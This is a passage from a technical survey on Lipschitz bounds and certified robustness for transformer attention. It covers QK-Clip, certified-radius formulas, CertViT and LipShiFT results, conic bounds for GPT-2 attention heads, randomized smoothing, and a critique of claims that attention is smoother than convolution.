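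Large scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT* measured scores of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model, and found 26 to 28 heads above Kimi K2's threshold of 100. The paper attributes these large scores to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention by design, and to the biases in the queries and keys. During fine-tuning, the largest score in the model changed by no more than 1%, whether the optimizer was AdamW, Muon or the paper's own variant. Clipping at 100 would have altered those heads for no benefit, so the paper's comparison runs used a separate threshold for each head, set 10% above its largest score in the first ten steps.

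The largest score is an imperfect warning sign because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A query with a score of 4,800 for every token spreads its attention evenly, as it would if every score were zero. Reducing the weights shrinks both the part the scores share and the differences between them.

### Score growth, stability and useful bounds

The claim that these methods limit scores is the easiest to support, because for several of them it follows from the formula. Query-key normalization without learned gains limits the scores for every input. QK-Clip responds to scores the model has already produced, so scores on a new text can still exceed the threshold. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* defines a stricter version of QK-Clip that clips according to the product of the largest query and key lengths. This version covers every possible pairing of the queries and keys already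 produced, but still not every input.

The claim that they stabilize training rests on experiments, and its support varies by method.

| Method | Evidence that it stabilizes training | Bound for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Tied L2 attention | 18 layers at a fixed learning rate, on one small dataset | Finite under some conditions, but very large |
| LipsFormer | ImageNet training without warmup | About $10^{130}$ when retrained on text |
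| Weight limits of 1 | Stable at 145 million parameters, with 21% accuracy | 10 |
| Weight limits of 16 | Stable at 145 million parameters, with 39.5% accuracy | $10^{264}$ |
| Spectral reparameterization | Fewer failures in image and translation models | None fixed in advance |
| Query-key normalization | Wide use at large scale, but little isolated evidence here | None by itself |
| QK-Clip | Used in Kimi K2 and Motif 3, unnecessary in one fine-tuning study | None by itself |

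The evidence for useful Lipschitz bounds is much weaker. Only the Shakespeare model combines a small bound with good performance on its task. Limiting attention scores cannot produce a small bound alone, even under generous assumptions. Suppose a threshold of 100 held for every possible input, so that $S=100$ in the earlier bound for normalized tokens, and the value matrix had norm 1. For 100 tokens, each attention branch would still have a bound of $\sqrt n\,(1+S)+S$, or 1,110. The bounds for twelve such branches would multiply to more than $10^{36}$, before counting the feed-forward branches or the slope of the normalization layers.

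## Certifying robustness to input perturbations

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input change smaller than a stated size can alter a classifier's prediction. If the classifier has a known Lipschitz bound, computing a certificate takes only one forward pass. But the certified size shrinks as the bound grows, and the bounds for whole transformers are often enormous.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

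A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores and $y$ the predicted class. The margin is the lead of $y$ over its closest rival:

$$M(x)=F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x).$$

Suppose $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ and the input moves by $\delta$. The lead of $y$ over another class $j$ is $(e_y-e_j)^\top F(x)$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y-e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance the scores move, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the margin, which gives the certified radius

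$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For a margin of 2, the radius is 1.41 if $L=1$ and 0.014 if $L=100$. With the bound of $10^{264}$ from the 145-million-parameter language model, the radius would be about $10^{-264}$. Brau and colleagues also give the formula for other norms. In the maximum norm, a factor of 2 replaces $\sqrt2$, because one score can fall by $L\|\delta\|$ while the other rises by the same amount.

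Training has to raise the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant $L$, because a larger margin alone does not guarantee a larger certified radius. For example, multiplying all scores by 10 makes both the margin and $L$ ten times larger and leaves the radius unchanged. One way to raise the margin relative to $L$ is to add the loss $\max(0,\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-M)$, where $M$ is the margin for the correct class. This loss is zero once the radius is at least a target $\varepsilon$. Brau and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz-bounded network trained without regard to margins may produce valid certificates with radii close to zero.

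### Certificates, attacks and bounds on one layer

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, the percentage that stay correct under every change of size up to $\varepsilon$. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss changes that would succeed. JaSMin, which penalizes near-ties in attention, improves accuracy under attack, so its gains are not guaranteed to hold against a stronger attack.

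A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. A model that confidently misclassifies an image can have a large certified radius around that image.

The $L$ in the certified-radius formula has to cover everything between the input and the scores, including the embedding, normalization, feed-forward and final layers. A Lipschitz bound for one attention layer is therefore not enough to certify a radius.

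Most certified results for images use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A change of this size could shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 image by only 0.65 of a step each. The radius is therefore far below what a person would notice.

### Transformers with a built-in Lipschitz bound

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) certified vision transformers with L2 attention. It started from pretrained models and alternated between a step that shrinks the weights and one that restores accuracy. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) compared the results with those of convolutional networks and of its own design, which replaces attention. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of images classified correctly and the percentage certified at 36/255. "Extra images" means training also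 used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, convolutional | 2 million | 77.0 / 60.0 | – | – |
| SOC, convolutional | 27 million | 76.4 / 63.0 | 47.8 / 34.8 | – |
| SLL, convolutional with residual connections | 236 million | 73.3 / 65.8 | 46.5 / 36.5 | – |
| LiResNet, the same type, extra images | 49 million | 82.1 / 70.0 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
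| CHORD LiResNet, extra images | 49 million | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |
| CertViT, L2 attention | 41 to 91 million | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT, no attention | 49 million | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, extra images | 49 million | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – |

CertViT classifies CIFAR-10 images about as well as the small GloRo network, which has a twentieth as many parameters, but it certifies only about half as many images. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are slightly larger, CertViT certifies almost none.

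Gupta and Verma conclude from the L2 bound that self-attention gives transformers an intrinsically high Lipschitz constant. They add that simply reducing the constant leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. But the L2 bound can be far above the true sensitivity, as in the earlier 65-token example, so CertViT's low certified accuracy could come from a sensitive network, a loose bound or both.

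*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested transformers built entirely from Lipschitz parts, with several kinds of linear layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None did better than a LiResNet of the same configuration. The paper concludes that the available substitutes for self-attention do not have tight enough bounds. It also wrongly attributes ordinary attention's lack of a Lipschitz constant to the softmax, which is itself Lipschitz.

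For text, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes every linear operation in attention orthogonal, so none of them can lengthen a vector. It then bounds attention as a whole by combining bounds on the individual softmax weights. The paper reports better certification than earlier methods for transformers on several language tasks. Orthogonal matrices alone do not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10, every projection weight is 1, which is orthogonal in one dimension, yet the slope is 67. A constant of 1 therefore also requires limiting the tokens or changing the attention formula.

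### Replacing attention with shifts

LipShiFT keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but exchanges information between image positions by shifting some channels to neighbouring positions. A shift only moves numbers, so it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and it has no weights to constrain. Menon and colleagues also replaced the normalization layers with CenterNorm and the activation function with one whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

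On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT certified 63.2% of the images, nearly twice as many as CertViT and about as many as the SOC convolutional network. LiResNet still certified more than LipShiFT when both used extra images.

The reported Lipschitz constants range from 27 on Tiny ImageNet to 427 for the CIFAR-10 model with extra images. The other CIFAR-10 model has a constant of 192, so certifying an image at 36/255 requires a margin of about 38. Training made the margins large enough for most images, so a network can have useful certificates even when its constant is far above 1.

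Under AutoAttack at the same radius, this model kept 65.0% accuracy. If its certificates are valid, its true robust accuracy lies between 63.2% and 65.0%, and at most 1.8% of the images are robust but uncertified because the bound is loose. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference between AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy is 4 points. Menon and colleagues call the AutoAttack results certified robustness scores in their conclusion, but only the lower figures are certified.

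The validity of these certificates is in question because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by $1-p$ at test time, where $p$ is the dropout rate. Their code uses PyTorch, whose standard dropout layer leaves all values unchanged at test time, so dropout provides no reason to lower the bound. With $p=0.6$, the largest rate they tried, the rescaling makes every certified radius 2.5 times larger. That rate gave the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute mainly to the rescaling, and the lowest ordinary accuracy. The original bound may be loose enough that the predictions are still stable at the stated radius, but the calculation does not prove this. Accuracy under AutoAttack did not fall below certified accuracy, so the attack did not contradict the certificates.

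*LipNeXt*, which Brau and colleagues describe, also uses shifts. It places each shift between an orthogonal matrix and its transpose, which makes that layer exactly 1-Lipschitz. Neither design shows that attention can be certified, because neither contains attention.

### Local bounds around an input

A global Lipschitz constant must cover the steepest slope anywhere, even if no small change to the current input can reach it. A local certificate uses a bound $L_r$ on the slope within distance $r$ of the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of $r$ and $M/(\sqrt2\,L_r)$.

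In the earlier example, a token $x$ has attention output $\tanh(10x)$. If the sign of the output decides the class, there is only one score, so the factor $\sqrt2$ drops out. At $x=0.5$ the output is almost 1, and the class changes at a distance of 0.5.

| Slope used | Value | Output divided by slope | Valid certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope anywhere | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest slope within 0.37 of $x$ | 2.6 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
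| Slope at $x$ alone | 0.0018 | 550 | None |

The local bound certifies a radius nearly four times as large as the global bound does. Using only the slope at $x$ would give a radius more than a thousand times too large, because it ignores the steep region near zero. A small Jacobian norm at a test image therefore does not certify robustness, even if it is measured exactly.

Local-Lip, a 2021 method that Menon and colleagues review, computes bounds of this kind for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 it certified 60.7% of images with a 2-million-parameter network, against 60.0% for GloRo's global bound. These figures are from Menon and colleagues' table, although they write that GloRo did much better than Local-Lip. A local bound for a transformer must also limit how much each attention weight can change within the region, and a bound on the largest change in the scores is often too crude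 for this.

### Bounding one operation at a time

Verification methods bound the output directly over a set of allowed inputs, without using a Lipschitz constant. The simplest is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and upper bound for every intermediate value. It is fast but ignores dependencies between these values. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. In attention, bounding each weight separately discards the constraint that the weights sum to one.

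Linear bound propagation keeps some of these dependencies. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions that hold over the interval its inputs can reach, then substitutes these functions backwards until it has a bound in terms of the original input. CROWN is a widely used version, and α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes of the linear functions. Researchers have applied this approach to transformers since 2020. Doing so requires bounds for products of two variables as well as for the softmax.

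*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains why even these bounds can be loose. Layer normalization, for example, computes a variance by adding up squares. If a token of width 768 can move a distance $\rho$ in any direction, it can add at most $\rho^2/768$ to the variance through its squared terms. A method that bounds each coordinate separately has to allow for every coordinate moving by $\rho$ at once, which overestimates this part by a factor of 767, and choosing better slopes does not remove the excess.

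Tests on GPT-2 small confirmed the effect for what remains of a block's output after subtracting its linear approximation. The theory predicted bounds that were too high by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller perturbation sizes, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as predicted.

### Conic programming for one attention head

Ataei's own method bounds how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when its input tokens vary within given sets. Let $h_j$ be the component of token $j$'s value in that direction and $s_j$ its score with the query. The output to maximize is

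$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Computing the highest attention score exactly is NP-hard when the query and a key can both vary within boxes, which limit each coordinate separately. This holds even with only two tokens. In the proof, each corner of the two boxes represents a way to divide the nodes of a graph into groups, and the highest score corresponds to the division that cuts the most edges. Finding that division is a standard NP-hard problem.

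Approximating the worst case is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient certificate can always bound it to within 1/200 of the range over which the output moves for heads in which one score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. The theorem applies to boxes. The complexity for balls, which limit only the total length of a change, remains open in general.

The problem becomes easy if the query stays fixed. The output is at least $\lambda$ exactly when

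$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\ge0.$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately. Repeating this for different values of $\lambda$ finds the worst case to any desired accuracy. If every token comes from a list of alternatives, one can run the same calculation for each possible query.

When the query varies over a box or ball, Ataei replaces the exact problem with a larger convex one that can be solved efficiently. It treats products of unknowns, such as an attention weight times the movement of its token, as new variables and links them by requiring the matrix of all the products to be positive semidefinite. This preserves the connection between where a head attends and what it reads. The error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, while the output's movement shrinks only linearly, so the bound is relatively more accurate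 for smaller perturbations.

The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of about 20 tokens. Each normalized token could move within a ball whose radius was a percentage of the token's length. For a query that attends to five tokens, the table shows the median overestimate as a fraction of the range over which the output can move.

| Query | Perturbation | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic method |
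|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

With a varying query and a 1% perturbation, CROWN overestimates the worst case by more than twice the output's range, and the conic method overestimates it by about a tenth of the range. The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. Ataei measured the error against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, but against the worst input found by a search when the query varied, so the true overestimates for a varying query could be slightly smaller.

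Even these small perturbations can change the attention weights a lot. In tests with 1% perturbations and up to 13 tokens, the certified upper limit on the least certain weight was typically about 14 times its lower limit. The method is also slow. With a varying query, one bound took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN needed about 0.02 seconds for five. A sparser version would scale only linearly with the number of tokens, but Ataei did not measure how much accuracy it would lose.

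These bounds apply only to single heads, so they do not certify any of GPT-2's predictions. Certifying a prediction would require carrying the bounds through the feed-forward layers, the normalization steps and all 12 blocks. For now, they are mainly useful for telling whether a large bound comes from a loose method or a sensitive head, which was not possible from CertViT's results.

### Word substitutions

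A text classifier maps each word in a finite vocabulary to a fixed vector, its embedding. A certificate covers a word substitution only if the new word's embedding lies within the certified radius of the original's. Synonyms' embeddings are not guaranteed to be that close. For example, two vectors of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, so a certificate for changes of up to 1% of that length would not cover a swap between them.

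Each additional substitution moves the input further. Suppose a classifier has a certified radius of 1.41 over the whole sequence and each synonym lies at a distance of 1 from the original word. The certificate covers any single substitution, but two move the input by $\sqrt2$, right at the limit, and three move it by 1.73, beyond it. To cover a list of allowed substitutions, one squares the largest possible distance at each position, sums the squares and checks that the root of the sum is below the certified radius.

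This check can fail even when no substitution changes the prediction. A ball large enough to contain all the synonyms also contains vectors that belong to no word, and the prediction may change at one of those. The ball doesn't cover insertions, deletions, or synonyms that the model splits into more tokens than the original word, because these change the number of tokens.

Ataei's calculation finds a head's exact worst case over listed alternatives for each token, without using the ball. With 20 tokens and 10 alternatives for each, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, but the method needs only about 1,900 scores between different tokens. It applies directly to the first attention layer. After that layer, each token's vector depends on the whole text, so the vectors no longer vary independently within short lists.

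*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) handles sets of perturbations that the user can program. Each internal state of a text generator depends on all earlier ones, so precise verification takes a lot of computation. The paper rewrites a one-layer transformer as a two-layer recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another. Its method, ARC-Tran, uses this form to verify models and to train them to be certifiable.

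### Transformers and convolutional networks at the same radius

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They see Lipschitz attention as better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. The image results support this judgement, although the models differ more in how many images they certify than in the radius. CertViT and the convolutional networks all have certificates at 36/255, but CertViT's cover far fewer images. LipShiFT comes closer to the convolutional networks, but it does not use attention and its certificates depend on the questionable dropout factor. Ataei's newer results cover only single attention heads, so they do not change this judgement.

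The judgement applies to certificates from Lipschitz-bounded networks. Randomized smoothing, which Brau and colleagues also review, can certify any classifier, including an ordinary transformer. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the classifier outputs most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier outputs that class with probability at least $p>1/2$, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.32, more than twice 36/255.

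The formula does not contain the original network's Lipschitz constant, so loose attention bounds do not matter. However, each prediction needs many forward passes, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because sampling gives only an estimate of $p$. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier, which must still be accurate on noisy inputs.

### Does smoothness make transformers more robust?

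Chen (2024) argues in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* that attention layers are smoother than convolutional layers, and that this explains why vision transformers are more robust than ResNets, which are convolutional. In the theoretical part, Chen compares upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of randomly initialized layers, estimating them at about 0.7 for multi-head attention and 15 for convolution in one typical setting.

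A smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant does not imply a smaller constant, as Chen partly acknowledges by listing the lack of lower bounds as a limitation. The estimates also omit constant factors, and including them reverses the order. With the same settings and a probability of 90% in both theorems, Chen's full formulas give about 408 for attention and 63 for convolution. The attention theorem also assumes a score matrix of norm at least $2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights. For $\sigma=0.05$ this minimum is 800, but random matrices of the stated size give a norm below 1.

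The experiments use a measure called TopoLip. It summarizes the shape of the data after each layer, calculates how far this summary moves from one layer to the next, and takes the largest relative change in that movement. It does not compare the outputs for two nearby inputs, so it does not estimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Chen tested robustness on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

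| Model | TopoLip | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | 0.97 | 77.8 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | 1.15 | 85.2 | 60.8 | 75.8 |
| Vision transformer, large | 0.82 | 87.0 | 41.4 | 36.1 |
| ResNet18 | 2.29 | 90.9 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| ResNet50 | 1.45 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| ResNet101 | 1.50 | 91.8 | 51.9 | 75.0 |

The base transformer is more accurate than every ResNet on noisy images and slightly more accurate on snow. But the large transformer has the lowest TopoLip value and the worst accuracy under both corruptions, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Chen also tested networks made only of attention layers. Their accuracy hardly fell under corruption, but it had little room to fall because they classified only 34% and 12% of clean images correctly.

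Convolution is smoother than dot-product attention in the worst case. With fixed weights, convolution is a linear map with a finite Lipschitz constant, while attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs and can amplify changes thousands of times on normalized ones. Attention could still be smoother on typical images, but accuracy on corrupted images is weak evidence about worst-case sensitivity, because corruptions such as noise and snow are not chosen to fool the model. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given direction. A network with a slope of 100 in one direction and almost none in the others would therefore respond to random noise as if its slope were about 1.8.
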